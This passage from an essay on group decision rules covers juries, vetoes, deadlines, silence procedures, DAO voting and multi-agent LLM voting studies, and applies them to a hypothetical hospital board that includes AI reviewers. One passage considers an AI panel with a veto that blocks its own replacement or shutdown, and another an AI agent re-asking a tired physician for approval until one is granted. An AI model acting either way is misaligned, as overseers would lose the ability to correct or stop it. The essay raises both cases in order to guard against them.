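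A head count doesn't determine whether there is rough consensus. In one of Resnick's examples, a hundred participants approve a protocol, but a few warn that it will congest the network and has no way of backing off. If nobody answers them, there is no rough consensus. In another, a handful of experts have answered an objection, and the objector recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to repeat it. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, the chair may go ahead with five people in favour and a hundred against.

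Resnick also warns chairs about two kinds of false agreement. Sometimes objectors give up because they are worn out, and sometimes two sides trade, each dropping its objection to the other's proposal. In both cases the group still has to deal with the technical problem.

Rough consensus offers some defence against copied AI members, because a hundred copies making the same objection need only one answer. Resnick's recruits were recognisable because they had nothing to add, but a language model can produce a plausible technical reply every time the chair asks, and an expert may need an hour to find out that it is wrong.

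Rough consensus also gives the chair a great deal of power. If a manager chairs the hospital board, the effect of the physicians' warning about sepsis depends on whether that manager admits that nobody has answered it. The nurses would get an answer about the extra work, but they would still have to do it.

### The liberum veto

Under unanimity, a single objector can reject an answer without giving a reason. In the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, any deputy could end a session by refusing consent, and this *liberum veto* cancelled everything the session had agreed, not just the bill in dispute. In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, refused to let a session run past its time limit, and the Sejm broke up without passing any laws. Deputies later used the veto so often that under Augustus III, who reigned for about thirty years until 1763, only one Sejm passed any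 legislation.

The veto also made the Sejm cheap to obstruct. A foreign government that wanted to stop a tax for the army had to bribe only one deputy, whereas under majority rule it would have had to win the support of half of them. Russia and Prussia preferred a weak neighbour and worked to keep the veto in place. The Poles could avoid it by forming a confederation, a special kind of Sejm that decided by majority, and the constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the veto. By the end of 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country between them. The veto was not the only cause, but it had made reform very difficult for more than a century.

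### How the rule changes a jury

Juries offer better evidence about how a threshold affects discussion, because researchers can give different juries the same case. Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington did this for their book *Inside the Jury* (1983). *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science* (Saltzburg, 1985) reviews the design and the results.

The researchers recruited volunteers from the jury pools of three Massachusetts counties and formed 69 juries of twelve. Every jury watched the same videotaped re-enactment of a murder trial. They randomly assigned 23 juries to reach a unanimous verdict, 23 to reach a verdict with ten votes and 23 to reach one with eight.

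| Votes needed | Average deliberation | Juries convicting of first-degree murder | Of second-degree murder | Of manslaughter | Juries with no verdict | Average dissenters when a jury reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 138 minutes | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 of 12 | 103 minutes | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 8 of 12 | 75 minutes | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 2.9 |

Juries that had to be unanimous took longer partly because they needed more votes, but the discussions also differed. Juries that could decide by majority voted earlier, and their large factions gained members faster. These juries were also slightly more likely to argue about verdicts from the start instead of first going through the evidence together. Members of their small factions spoke less, and their jurors rated the deliberations as less careful and serious.

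It is much less clear whether unanimous juries reached better verdicts. The researchers thought they did, because only juries that didn't need unanimity convicted the defendant of first-degree murder, a verdict they considered excessive. But by chance, a larger share of members in the juries that needed ten votes had favoured that verdict from the start (28%, against 21% in the unanimous juries). To account for this, the researchers compared juries that each began with four to six such members. Four of the ten juries that needed ten votes convicted of first-degree murder, and none of the five unanimous juries did.

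Saltzburg argues that the evidence could have supported any of the verdicts, including not guilty. The researchers' "correct" answer, second-degree murder, was the verdict in the original trial, and real juries may often settle on it as a compromise because they have to be unanimous. Most of the volunteers had served on juries before, and they may have taken the unfamiliar majority rule as a hint to stop once they had the votes. Nobody told them to hear the minority out first. A hospital board could give its members that instruction or set a minimum hearing period. The study tested neither measure, but either might lead to a more thorough discussion without requiring unanimity.

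Another experiment, Friedman and Shaver's *The Effect on Jury Deliberations and Decisions in Mock Criminal Cases*, found that the decision rule made no difference to conviction rates. Jurors participated least in discussion in twelve-person juries that did not have to be unanimous.

### Why unanimity might convict more innocent people

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue in *Convicting the Innocent* that requiring unanimity may make juries more likely to convict innocent defendants, even though the rule seems to protect them, because jurors who think strategically vote differently under a stricter rule.

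Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, and each of twelve jurors has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. The jurors cannot compare clues, and they consider convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one. One juror's clue points to innocence. If a conviction must be unanimous, that juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven all vote guilty. If those eleven are voting according to their clues, the odds of guilt are then nearly 4,800 to 1, even after counting the juror's own clue, so the juror should vote guilty.

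The other jurors can reason in the same way, and a guilty vote is then weaker evidence of a guilty clue. In the model's equilibrium, a juror with an innocent clue gains nothing by switching from one vote to the other. With twelve jurors, such a juror votes guilty 82% of the time. The table gives the resulting errors and those for a rule that requires seven votes, under which jurors can follow their clues.

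| Jury and rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors, unanimous | 14% | 50% |
| 6 jurors, unanimous | 19% | 48% |
| 12 jurors, unanimous | 21% | 48% |
| 12 jurors, 7 votes to convict | 4% | 12% |

If all twelve followed their clues under unanimity, they would convict an innocent defendant about once in 1.9 million trials.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the argument in the laboratory. They varied the size of the jury (three or six), the rule (majority or unanimity) and whether the jurors could deliberate. Under unanimity, many participants voted guilty when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts. But the juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the model's prediction. The researchers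 could explain both results by assuming that jurors sometimes vote against their own best judgement. A jury is then quite likely to contain at least one stray vote to acquit, which is enough to prevent a conviction under unanimity.

The theory also changes if jurors can talk, or if a split jury leads to a new trial. *Convicting the Innocent* assumes that a single vote to acquit produces an acquittal. If acquittal must also be unanimous, a juror's vote can matter when all the others favour acquittal as well as when they all favour conviction, so the juror can no longer assume that the others saw signs of guilt. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that under fairly general conditions of this kind, jurors do best to vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

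A voting threshold can change the votes themselves. The case for requiring all three of the hospital's AI reviewers to approve a discharge assumed that they would vote the same way under any rule, but a reviewer told that the other two must also approve might become more lenient. The hospital should test its reviewers with the same instructions they will have in use, including anything about the threshold.

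### Voting and consensus among AI agents

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways for AI agents to settle on an answer. In most of the experiments, three copies of the small model Llama 3 8B, each with a different expert persona, discussed a question. Under the three consensus rules, they revised a shared answer until more than 50%, more than 66% or all of them agreed to it. Under the four voting rules, they discussed for three rounds and then chose among several answers by simple, ranked, approval or cumulative voting (in which each agent divides 25 points among the answers). "Consensus" here means only that enough agents agreed, and nobody checked whether the group had answered every objection.

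Consensus did better on three tests of knowledge, by 2.3, 4.9 and 1.3 percentage points. These gains are small, given that results often varied by two or three points between runs. Voting did better on three tests of reasoning, by 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and 0.2 on the third test, an average of 13.2. Within reading comprehension, however, consensus did better on questions that the text didn't answer.

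The strictness of the consensus rule made little difference to overall accuracy. In a group of three, two agents already make up more than 66%, so the two looser rules may have been equivalent. Agents took an average of 1.42 rounds to reach consensus and 3.38 to decide by voting, but the voting groups had to talk for three rounds first. Approval voting failed to produce a decision 59% of the time, because agents tended to approve every answer.

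*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 264 yes-or-no questions about whether a Japanese statute supported a legal conclusion. Its consensus rule required unanimity, but a supermajority was enough if the agents ran out of turns.

| Model | Single agent, plain prompt | Consensus | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 88.6% | 85.2% |
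| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The two larger models did better with consensus and the two smaller ones with voting. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models find and correct each other's errors, whereas smaller ones tend to adopt whichever answer comes first. That may be right, but the two rules differed by only about six to thirteen questions per model, and both larger models belong to the same family. For two of the four models, neither rule beat a single agent with a plain prompt. All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, so a hospital with better ones would have to run its own comparison.

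In both studies, longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy, while adding agents slightly raised it. Kaesberg and colleagues also improved performance by up to 3.3% by having every agent draft an answer before seeing the others'. A panel of AI reviewers could easily take the same precaution.

These findings don't show how the board should decide when its members' interests conflict. In both experiments every question had a right answer, every agent was trying to find it, and no agent was affected by the result. Nobody had a reason to hold out for a better deal, and such holdouts are the main drawback of unanimity in Buchanan and Tullock's account. Quick agreement among copies of a model therefore doesn't mean that nurses and managers could agree quickly. The jury studies have the same limitation, since the verdict doesn't apply to the jurors.

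### A veto for the patients or the AI panel

The patients have the strongest claim to a veto, because they bear the greatest risk and have no power with a threshold of 8. With a veto, they would have a swing in 8 of the 16 combinations of the other blocs' votes, while management, the physicians and the AI panel would each fall from 8 swings to 4. The nurses would still have none. The share of combinations that pass would fall from 50% to 25%.

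A general veto would also let the patients' delegate block matters unrelated to the risk to patients, or demand concessions in return for consent. Whoever chose that delegate would become very important, as the Polish example suggests.

Limiting the veto to safety grounds would help, but someone has to decide what counts as safety. If the patients decide, they have a general veto in practice, because almost any dispute in a hospital can involve safety, even one about the rota, since tired nurses make mistakes. If the majority decides, it can dismiss objections it dislikes. The decision should go to somebody outside the board, such as an independent medical reviewer.

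The patients would have to name the harm, say who is at risk and explain what evidence would satisfy them. Discharges of those patients would wait until the board replied in writing. If the patients still objected, the reviewer would decide by a fixed date whether the reply was good enough. As in rough consensus, objections would have to be answered, but the reviewer would make the final judgement instead of the chair. The reviewer would also have to consider the danger of doing nothing, because people can die waiting for a bed.

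A veto for the AI panel is easier to justify over individual discharges than over policy. If the panel wrongly stops a discharge, a patient stays an extra night, which the hospital considers one twentieth as harmful as a wrong discharge. A doctor could review the case and overrule the panel with written reasons. The veto would offer little protection where the panel misses the same problems as the triage AI.

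With a veto over policy, the panel would have a swing in 12 of the 16 combinations, while management and the physicians would each have a swing in 4. The suppliers would in effect hold much of the panel's power, because they could change its position with an update. The panel could also block a motion to replace it or to switch off the triage AI. Any veto the hospital gives an AI system should therefore exclude decisions about AI systems' own powers, and should never prevent people from turning an AI system off.

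## Deadlines and what happens when time runs out

If the patients' delegate can hold up discharges by raising a safety objection, the independent reviewer needs a deadline for ruling on it, because an objection that stays open forever works like a veto. People sometimes ask for a "forced timeout" in such cases, which can mean either a latest time by which the group must decide or accept the default, or a minimum hearing period during which the group may not decide.

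A board needs a minimum hearing period so that management can't send out a motion at four o'clock and close the vote at five. It also needs a latest time for deciding, because otherwise a bloc that likes the present arrangement could ask for another report every month and the board would never decide.

When the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, prepares a working group's charter, the discussion must last at least 28 days and at most six months, according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*. The W3C introduced this phase partly to solve small problems before they turn into formal objections (W3C, 2025).

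### Why agreements come late

People who bargain tend to agree just before the deadline. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker described experiments in which agreements clustered near the end of the allotted time. The terms varied between experiments much more than the timing did. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) cites later experiments in which most agreements came in the final seconds and people conceded faster as the deadline approached.

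Each side in a negotiation has reasons to wait. A side that concedes early may give up something the other was about to stop asking for, and an offer made in the last minute leaves no time for a counteroffer. But both may wait too long. *Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* cites estimates that at least a third of negotiations may fail in one setting and more than half in another, although a moderate deadline still seems to help.

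*Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports that tight deadlines hardly changed people's first proposals or concessions, but led to more failed negotiations and fewer equal splits. Failures increased more for pairs whose first proposals conflicted more. Chairs often most want a short deadline when their group disagrees strongly, but these results suggest that it is also riskiest then.

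These experiments are about dividing something of value, so they fit the nurses' dispute over workload better than the physicians' warning about sepsis. A deadline may push management to offer the nurses more staff, but it doesn't shorten the time the physicians need to review old patient records.

Because of the deadline effect, the final wording of a deal may also appear on the last afternoon, when nobody has time to check how it would affect patients. A hearing period protects very little if it ends before the last changes to the text.

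### Who gains from each default

Members who like the default outcome that applies when time runs out have little reason to compromise, because they only have to wait. The choice of default therefore shifts bargaining power toward them before discussion begins.

| When time runs out | Who gains | Tactic it invites |
|---|---|---|
| The motion passes | Its proposer | Sending it when opponents are away |
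| The motion fails | Its opponents | Talking until the deadline |
| The present state continues | Whoever benefits from it now | Letting talks on a replacement fail |
| The threshold falls | A bloc just short of the normal threshold | Waiting instead of compromising |
| Another body decides | Whoever expects that body to agree | Provoking a deadlock |

A failed motion usually has the same result as continuing the present state, but not when a permission is about to expire. Suppose the hospital may use the triage AI until 31 December and the board is voting on an extension. If the motion fails, the hospital must stop using the AI after that date, whereas continuing the present state would keep it in use.

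Lowering the voting threshold after a deadline can remove a small bloc's influence entirely. Suppose starting the discharges takes 10 of the board's 15 votes, but only 8 once the deadline has passed. Management and the physicians have 8 between them. Under the normal rule, they might offer the nurses extra staff in return for 2 more votes, but if the threshold is about to drop, they can offer nothing and wait. The AI agents that Nguyen and colleagues tested had a similar rule, since a supermajority was enough once their turns ran out. However, those agents had nothing to gain by waiting, so their results can't show this problem.

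The safest default for the hospital depends on which mistake is harder to undo. A patient kept an extra week can still go home, so the worse mistake is an early discharge that leads to a death. This favours keeping the doctors' review in place when a motion to start discharges runs out of time, even though that helps the motion's opponents. It also strengthens the case for a firm latest time, because otherwise the opponents could get their way without ever voting.

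### Silence as consent

NATO (2023) states that it makes all its decisions by consensus. It often establishes consensus without a vote. Michel explains in *NATO Decisionmaking* that some ambassadors may have no instructions from their governments when they meet. The secretary general or the committee's chair can then circulate a draft with a deadline. If no ally objects in writing by then, the draft is approved. An ally that objects "breaks silence", and the draft normally goes back to the committee for more work.

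Silence can let a reluctant government avoid choosing between supporting a decision and blocking it. During the Kosovo war in 1999, polls found that about 95% of the Greek public opposed NATO's intervention. The Greek government did not break silence on the key decisions and stayed out of combat operations. Michel thinks that if the ambassadors had had to raise their hands, domestic pressure might have forced Greece to vote no, and one or two other governments might have followed.

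NATO's silence procedure puts pressure on a lone objector. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure* (2004) notes that a government may stay silent because it doesn't want to stand alone. That makes silence poor evidence of agreement. Objecting was easier in February 2003, when Belgium, France and Germany all broke silence on a proposal to plan Turkey's defence against a possible attack from Iraq.

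The outcome of a deadlock can depend heavily on which body gets the question next. The allies moved Turkey's request to NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat. Germany dropped its opposition, and Belgium, now isolated, did the same. The committee agreed on 16 February, six days after Turkey had formally asked for consultations, even though France had not changed its position.

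The European Union reserves silence procedures for narrower matters. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) allows the governments' ministers to use one for replies to parliamentary questions, appointments to two advisory committees, decisions to consult other bodies, and carrying out agreed foreign policy. The period is normally three working days for the first three uses. An objection from any member blocks adoption.

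The Council of the European Union's notice *Simplified Written Procedure* (2026) shows how short a deadline for objections can be. It was sent on Thursday 23 July 2026 and gave governments until four o'clock the following Monday to object to a set of draft replies, which their ambassadors' committee had already examined on the Wednesday. For the hospital, such a procedure might suit a correction to the minutes, but hardly a decision to let patients leave without seeing a doctor.

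Because volunteers on open-source software projects live in different time zones, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many such projects, recommends voting periods of at least 72 hours. It also allows "lazy consensus", in which a contributor announces a change and goes ahead if nobody objects within, say, three days. A project that requires review before any code change can't use lazy consensus for code.

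Silence isn't enough to approve a code change in an ordinary Apache vote. The change needs three votes in favour and no veto, and a veto counts only if it comes with a technical reason. Without that support, the contributor withdraws or revises the change, or it stays pending. The Apache Software Foundation's guide for new projects recommends lazy consensus for routine work such as website updates, but lists "silence misread as agreement" as a common mistake, because silence may hide confusion or apathy.

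A silence procedure is least reliable when only one member has a reason to object. Suppose anyone who dislikes a proposal has a 70% chance of noticing it and replying within 72 hours. If three members dislike it and act independently, the chance that at least one objects is 97%. If only the patients' delegate dislikes it, three in ten such proposals would pass unopposed. A longer period would help, as would a rule that blocs directly affected by a proposal must reply before it can pass.

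### Last calls and formal objections

The IETF, the internet standards body that works by rough consensus, sets minimum times but almost no maximum ones. A proposal must be available for at least two weeks before anyone can recommend it as a standard. The IETF's steering group then announces a "last call", when anyone, including outsiders, may comment. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft update of the rules, requires a last call of at least two weeks for a first-level standard, or four if no working group prepared the proposal. The longer period makes sense because fewer people will have examined such a proposal.

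A standard must spend at least six months at the first level before it can move up. If it has changed a great deal by then, the steering group may send it back to the beginning as a new document, and the waiting period starts again. Someone who disagrees with a decision has two months to start an appeal.

Salz and Bradner's draft deliberately sets no maximum time for handling appeals, because the IETF values real agreement more than speed. One of the few time limits on inaction is that a working draft expires if nobody changes it for six months. This approach suits voluntary standards because companies can keep using the old standard or build something themselves in the meantime. The board can't copy it because people waiting for hospital beds have no such alternative.

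When someone formally objects to a W3C decision, a staff member has 90 days to investigate and seek a solution that satisfies both sides, according to W3C's guide to formal objections. If that fails, the objection goes to a Council drawn from two of the organisation's boards and its staff. The Council can overrule the objection, so that the decision stands, or sustain it, which cancels the decision and sends the group back to work.

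Objectors have to make their own case. They can't expect the Council to do the research for them if they write only that a proposal is "bad for privacy". The Council's report must explain its decision and, under W3C's template for these reports, should address each argument in the objection.

The W3C lists ten formal Councils. After deliberating, five overruled the objections and one upheld them. Three unanimously adopted the staff's recommendation by a shortcut, and one passed its decision to the chief executive. The low success rate means that objectors mainly get a reasoned answer and seldom a different outcome. It doesn't show that the process is unfair, because easily solved objections should never reach a Council.

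Getting that answer can take a long time. Le Hégaret (2025) published an objection to the W3C's privacy principles on 12 September 2024 and announced eight months later, on 13 May 2025, that the Council had overruled it. A time limit on mediation doesn't limit the length of the whole process unless every later step has a time limit too.

### Timeouts between computers

Computer scientists have studied deadlines for groups of machines since the 1980s. A computer waiting for a message can't tell whether the sender has crashed or is merely slow. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that this limits what a procedure can guarantee. As Fan states the result, if messages can take any length of time and computers may crash, no deterministic procedure (one that involves no chance) can guarantee both safety (the computers never settle on different answers) and liveness (they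 always settle on one).

The proof shows that there is always a starting position from which the group could still reach either of two answers, and that delaying the right message at each step can keep both answers possible forever. This result requires only the possibility that one computer crashes. If the others wait for a missing message, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, they may contradict a computer that was only slow.

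Practical systems avoid the problem by making a slightly stronger assumption about timing, called partial synchrony. Messages may be very late for a while, but delays eventually stay below some limit. The computers don't need to know in advance when that will happen.

Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov used this assumption in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a well-known protocol from 1999. The protocol lets four computers agree on the order of incoming requests even if one is broken or sends false messages. One computer acts as leader and proposes an order, and the others check it with each other in two rounds of messages. An order is settled once three of the four have confirmed it. Any two groups of three share at least two computers, one of which must be working properly, so the computers can't settle two conflicting orders.

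The timeout protects the group from a leader that stalls:

1. When a computer learns of a request, it starts a timer.
2. If the timer runs out before the group has dealt with the request, the computer stops following the leader and calls for the next one in line.
3. Each computer that does so also passes on proof of what the group may already have settled.
4. When the next leader has such calls from three computers, including itself, it takes over and proposes those earlier orders again.
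5. If the new leader stalls as well, the computers move on to the one after it and wait twice as long.

Doubling the wait eventually makes the timers longer than the actual delays, so a working leader has time to finish. A timeout that is too short wastes time by replacing good leaders, but it never causes conflicting decisions, because an expired timer changes only who leads, and three computers must still confirm every order.

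The hospital could copy this part directly. If the chair hasn't opened a vote by the date in the timetable, the deputy chair should do so the next day, without needing the chair's permission. The IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page lists a similar proposal from June 2026, "The IETF Chair Has an Emergency Stand-In".

The analogy fails when people disagree about what to do. A working computer in Castro and Liskov's protocol will accept any valid order that enough others confirm, but the nurses have a preference, and waiting twice as long won't remove it. The protocol also allows for only a fixed number of faulty members, and a dissenting physician isn't faulty. A person who stays silent may be ill, still thinking, opposed, or unwilling to say so in front of the boss.

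People can also use a deadline to their advantage. A nurse who knows that management must settle by Friday can hold out until Thursday night, whereas a working computer does not delay its messages to gain leverage. Network designers can reasonably assume partial synchrony, which means that message delays will eventually stay within some limit, but nobody can assume that a board will eventually stop disagreeing.

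### Delays before and after a DAO vote

DAOs can build both kinds of timing rule into their software, and many delay the start of voting or the execution of a successful proposal. A delay before execution helps only if someone can cancel a malicious proposal or members can leave before it takes effect.

Neither delay stops a large holder from waiting until the last minute to vote. If a proposal is far short of its quorum, opponents may stay away to keep it there. A large holder can then push it past the quorum with a minute to go, leaving opponents no time to respond. OpenZeppelin, a company that publishes standard contracts for DAOs, offers software that keeps a vote open for a further set period if it reaches its quorum shortly before closing. With a two-day extension, a quorum reached one hour before the deadline would leave opponents two days to respond instead of an hour.

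Lido, which pools people's deposits of the cryptocurrency ether, lets holders of its governance token, LDO, vote on proposals. According to Lido's *Governance Stack*, they can vote for or against a proposal in the first phase but only against it in the second. A large holder therefore can't pass a proposal by surprise at the end.

Voters can still block a proposal at the end by backing it until the last moment and then switching sides. Lido discussed this risk in *Moving To Two-Phase Voting* and accepted it because it considered a sudden malicious proposal far more dangerous than a blocked routine one. The same document gives the community 48 hours to react.

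For some routine payments and settings, Lido instead treats silence as consent. Only approved accounts can make these proposals, which pass after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO object.

#### Lido's dual governance

The depositors whose ether Lido manages are not necessarily the people who vote. They receive a token called stETH in return for their deposits, and it gives them no vote on proposals. Since LDO holders could pass changes that harm them, Lido added a system called dual governance, in which growing opposition from depositors lengthens the delay before a decision takes effect. Lido lists these settings:

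| stETH locked in opposition | Effect on approved changes |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | At least 3 days' delay, then another 24 hours before execution |
| More than 1% | Blocked for 5 to 45 days |
| More than 10% | Blocked until the objectors have withdrawn their deposits |

Depositors object by locking their stETH in a separate contract. *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the original proposal, describes a delay that grows in proportion to the amount locked. If the delay rises evenly between the two thresholds, opposition of 5.5%, halfway between them, would hold a proposal up for about 25 days. During this time, the LDO holders can cancel the proposal, and the depositors can take their tokens back after a minimum of five hours.

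Above 10%, depositors can no longer change their minds. The system begins to withdraw all the locked deposits, a step Lido calls a "rage quit". According to Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance*, objectors then wait a further 60 to 180 days before they can collect their ether. The wait discourages bluffing, but it also applies to depositors who had good reason to object.

Opponents below 10% can't delay a proposal forever. A "cooldown" follows the blocking period, and during it LDO holders can carry out pending proposals even if more than 1% of stETH still opposes them. Runtime Verification, a company that checked the design, proved that the blocking period has a maximum length. It found no such limit for a rage quit, because depositors may need different amounts of time to collect their money.

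Dual governance shows how strongly people object better than a simple vote does, because objecting ties up their money. The change can still go ahead once the objectors have left, so they don't have the final say. This is reasonable for savers, who can withdraw, but a patient on a hospital ward can't withdraw in the same way. A hospital that extended the delay would therefore also have to answer the objection.

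Lido also sets a time limit on its emergency powers. A committee can immediately pause parts of the system if three of its six members agree. According to Lido, the pause ends automatically after 11 days unless LDO holders vote to extend it. Lido set the length at twice the time its voters need to react, plus one day, which leaves time for a second vote if too few people take part in the first.

### Fast machines and slow people

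An AI reviewer can read a motion and vote within seconds, while the nurses' delegate may need several days to reach colleagues on different shifts. Suppose the hospital board needs 8 votes to pass a motion and closes each ballot as soon as the result is certain. Management and the AI panel have 8 votes together, so they could pass a motion before anyone else had read it.

The AI panel's early vote could influence everyone who votes later, so a higher threshold wouldn't be enough. In Shi and colleagues' data, people who saw an AI's suggestions did worse than unaided groups on the items where the AI was wrong. The hospital should keep every ballot sealed until a fixed closing time and make the hearing period as long as its human members need. Making an AI reviewer wait a week does little harm if it can use that week to answer questions.

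AI systems can produce text much faster than people can read it. An AI proxy could send 60 pages of objections an hour before the hearing ends, or a supplier's system could answer one question with 60 pages of data. A hearing period measured in days gives little protection unless the board also limits how much material can arrive near its end.

The mismatch also appears when an AI agent needs a person's approval before it acts. Suppose the triage AI recommends a discharge at three in the morning and asks the physician on duty to approve it within 30 minutes. The physician may be too busy to answer before the request expires, so the hospital must decide in advance whether an expired request counts as approved or refused.

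With a wrong discharge 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary stay, automatic discharge is the better default only if fewer than 1 in 21 of the unanswered recommendations are wrong. The hospital can't use the AI's average error rate to check this, because physicians miss recommendations mainly on busy nights, when the patients and the AI's mistakes may not be typical. Until someone measures the error rate on unanswered recommendations, an expired recommendation should not lead to discharge.

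Asking a second physician before the request expires would help. If each physician independently missed a fifth of requests, only 4% would go unanswered by both. But on a night when the whole ward is overloaded, they will probably miss the same requests, so a second physician would help less than that figure suggests.

A refusal by default also has to hold when the agent repeats its request. If an agent can ask again every half hour, and a tired physician carelessly approves 5% of requests, the chance of at least one approval after 20 requests is 64%. The agent should be able to ask again only if something relevant has changed. Approvals also need to expire, because a patient who was well enough to leave at noon may have a fever by six.

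Silence can safely count as a yes for actions that are easy to reverse, such as reserving transport that the hospital can cancel free of charge. Apache similarly uses lazy consensus for routine changes and requires explicit votes for others. Someone other than the agent should decide which actions count as reversible.

### A timetable for the hospital board

The timetable below is for a motion to let the triage AI discharge patients, which needs 10 of the 15 votes. All days are working days. Unless the motion passes, doctors continue to review every discharge.

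| Day | What happens | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary sends the motion, the evidence and the timetable to every bloc's delegate and deputy | The clock does not start |
| 5 | Amendments close. The human blocs submit a first view, and the secretary then releases the AI panel's opinion | The opinion goes out anyway |
| 10 | Objections close | The motion goes ahead |
| 15 | The proposer answers each objection in writing and fixes the text | The motion lapses |
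| 17 | Blocs confirm or withdraw their safety objections | The objection counts as answered but stays on the record |
| 22 | The independent reviewer rules on the answers | A deputy rules by day 25. If the deputy doesn't, the patients concerned stay under doctors' review |
| 26–28 | The blocs vote, and the secretary opens all ballots at the end | A missing ballot adds nothing to the 10 votes |
| 33 | Discharges may begin | Doctors continue to review every discharge |

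If no safety objection remains on day 17, the vote runs from day 18 to day 20 and discharges may begin on day 25. If the reviewer finds the answers inadequate, the patients concerned stay under doctors' review and the board votes on the rest. The five days between the vote and the first discharges leave time for staff to prepare and for anyone to report a mistake in the count.

**Delay tactics.** An opponent could use an AI proxy to file 200 objections on day 10, hoping that the proposer will miss the day 15 deadline and the motion will lapse. Each bloc should therefore name at most five objections that need a written answer and give the evidence for each. Further objections would be recorded but would not pause the time limit. If the chair tries to delay the vote, the deputy chair opens it a day late, and if the deputy also fails to open it, the secretary does so the day after.

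Supporters can use delaying tactics too, by bringing back a defeated motion every month until they wear the opponents out. The board could refuse to hear the same motion again for six months unless the proposer has new evidence.

**Last-minute amendments.** Suppose the motion covers only patients under 75, and management removes the age limit on day 15. The physicians would have no chance to object on behalf of older patients. After day 5, the proposer should therefore be able to change the text without delay only if the change keeps more patients under doctors' review. Any other change adds 10 days, five for new objections and five for answers. A second such change restarts the proposal as a new motion at day 0.

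Opponents can't trigger this extension by themselves, because only the proposer can change the text after amendments have closed. The Council of the European Union guards against surprises more strictly, since its members must agree unanimously to add an item to the agenda at the start of a meeting. On the hospital board, a unanimity rule would let one bloc stop even a useful late correction.

The longest route, with a reopened hearing and two missed openings of the vote, takes 45 working days, or nine weeks. The shortest takes five weeks, which is slow for a motion nobody opposes, and people will wait for beds in the meantime. The board could shorten the timetable for a small trial that it can easily stop, but it should keep the rule that the hearing continues after a major change to the text.

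**Absent members.** Because a motion needs 10 of all 15 votes, a bloc that stays away has the same effect as one that votes no, but it can't stop the meeting by denying a quorum. If the nurses are absent, the three large blocs can still pass the motion with 12 votes, but if the physicians are absent, management, the AI panel and the nurses must all agree for it to pass.

A bloc could still lose its vote through illness. If both its delegate and its deputy are unavailable, it should be able to give written voting instructions to another bloc once the text is final. The Council of the European Union lets each member vote on behalf of at most one other, and the hospital could adopt the same limit to prevent management from collecting everyone else's votes before a holiday.

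This timetable is far too slow for stopping discharges that are already harming people. The senior physician on duty should be able to suspend those discharges at once for up to 10 working days. The board could then vote on two days' notice, and would need only 6 votes to stop them. Ten days leaves time for a second vote if the first goes wrong. If the board doesn't stop the discharges, the suspension ends, and nobody can renew it on the same evidence.

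## Why members keep dissent to themselves, and what brings it out

The board's timetable allows ten working days for objections, which helps only if members raise the objections they have. A nurse who thinks the motion is dangerous may stay quiet to avoid annoying the physicians, or may assume that the physicians know better. Psychologists call the first reason normative influence and the second informational influence. The two need different remedies, because a secret ballot will bring out the objection of a nurse who is only avoiding trouble, but not of one who now believes the physicians are right.

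### Alone against a majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), volunteers went along with the group about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. The pressure reached full strength with a majority of three, as *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes, and even volunteers who never gave in often felt they had to explain themselves.

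A patients' delegate who speaks after the hospital's three large blocs therefore already faces a majority big enough to have had the full effect on Asch's volunteers. Conformity also depends on who is in the majority. In a 1990 version of the experiment, public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the volunteer's own group and 8% when it belonged to another. A physician may find it harder to contradict other physicians than to contradict management.

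The decision rule also affects who speaks. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker had 94 groups of five discuss how to share out money. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority vote or had to be unanimous. Under majority rule, outnumbered women spoke much less than their share. The gap disappeared when groups with few women had to be unanimous, and when groups with many women used majority rule.

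This is likely because a majority can decide without an outnumbered member's vote, but a group that must be unanimous can't. The hospital might get some of the same benefit, without giving every bloc a veto, by requiring a written answer to each bloc's objection, though the experiment didn't test that.

### Facts that only one member knows

Silence harms a group's decision most when members know different things. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share what each of them alone knows.

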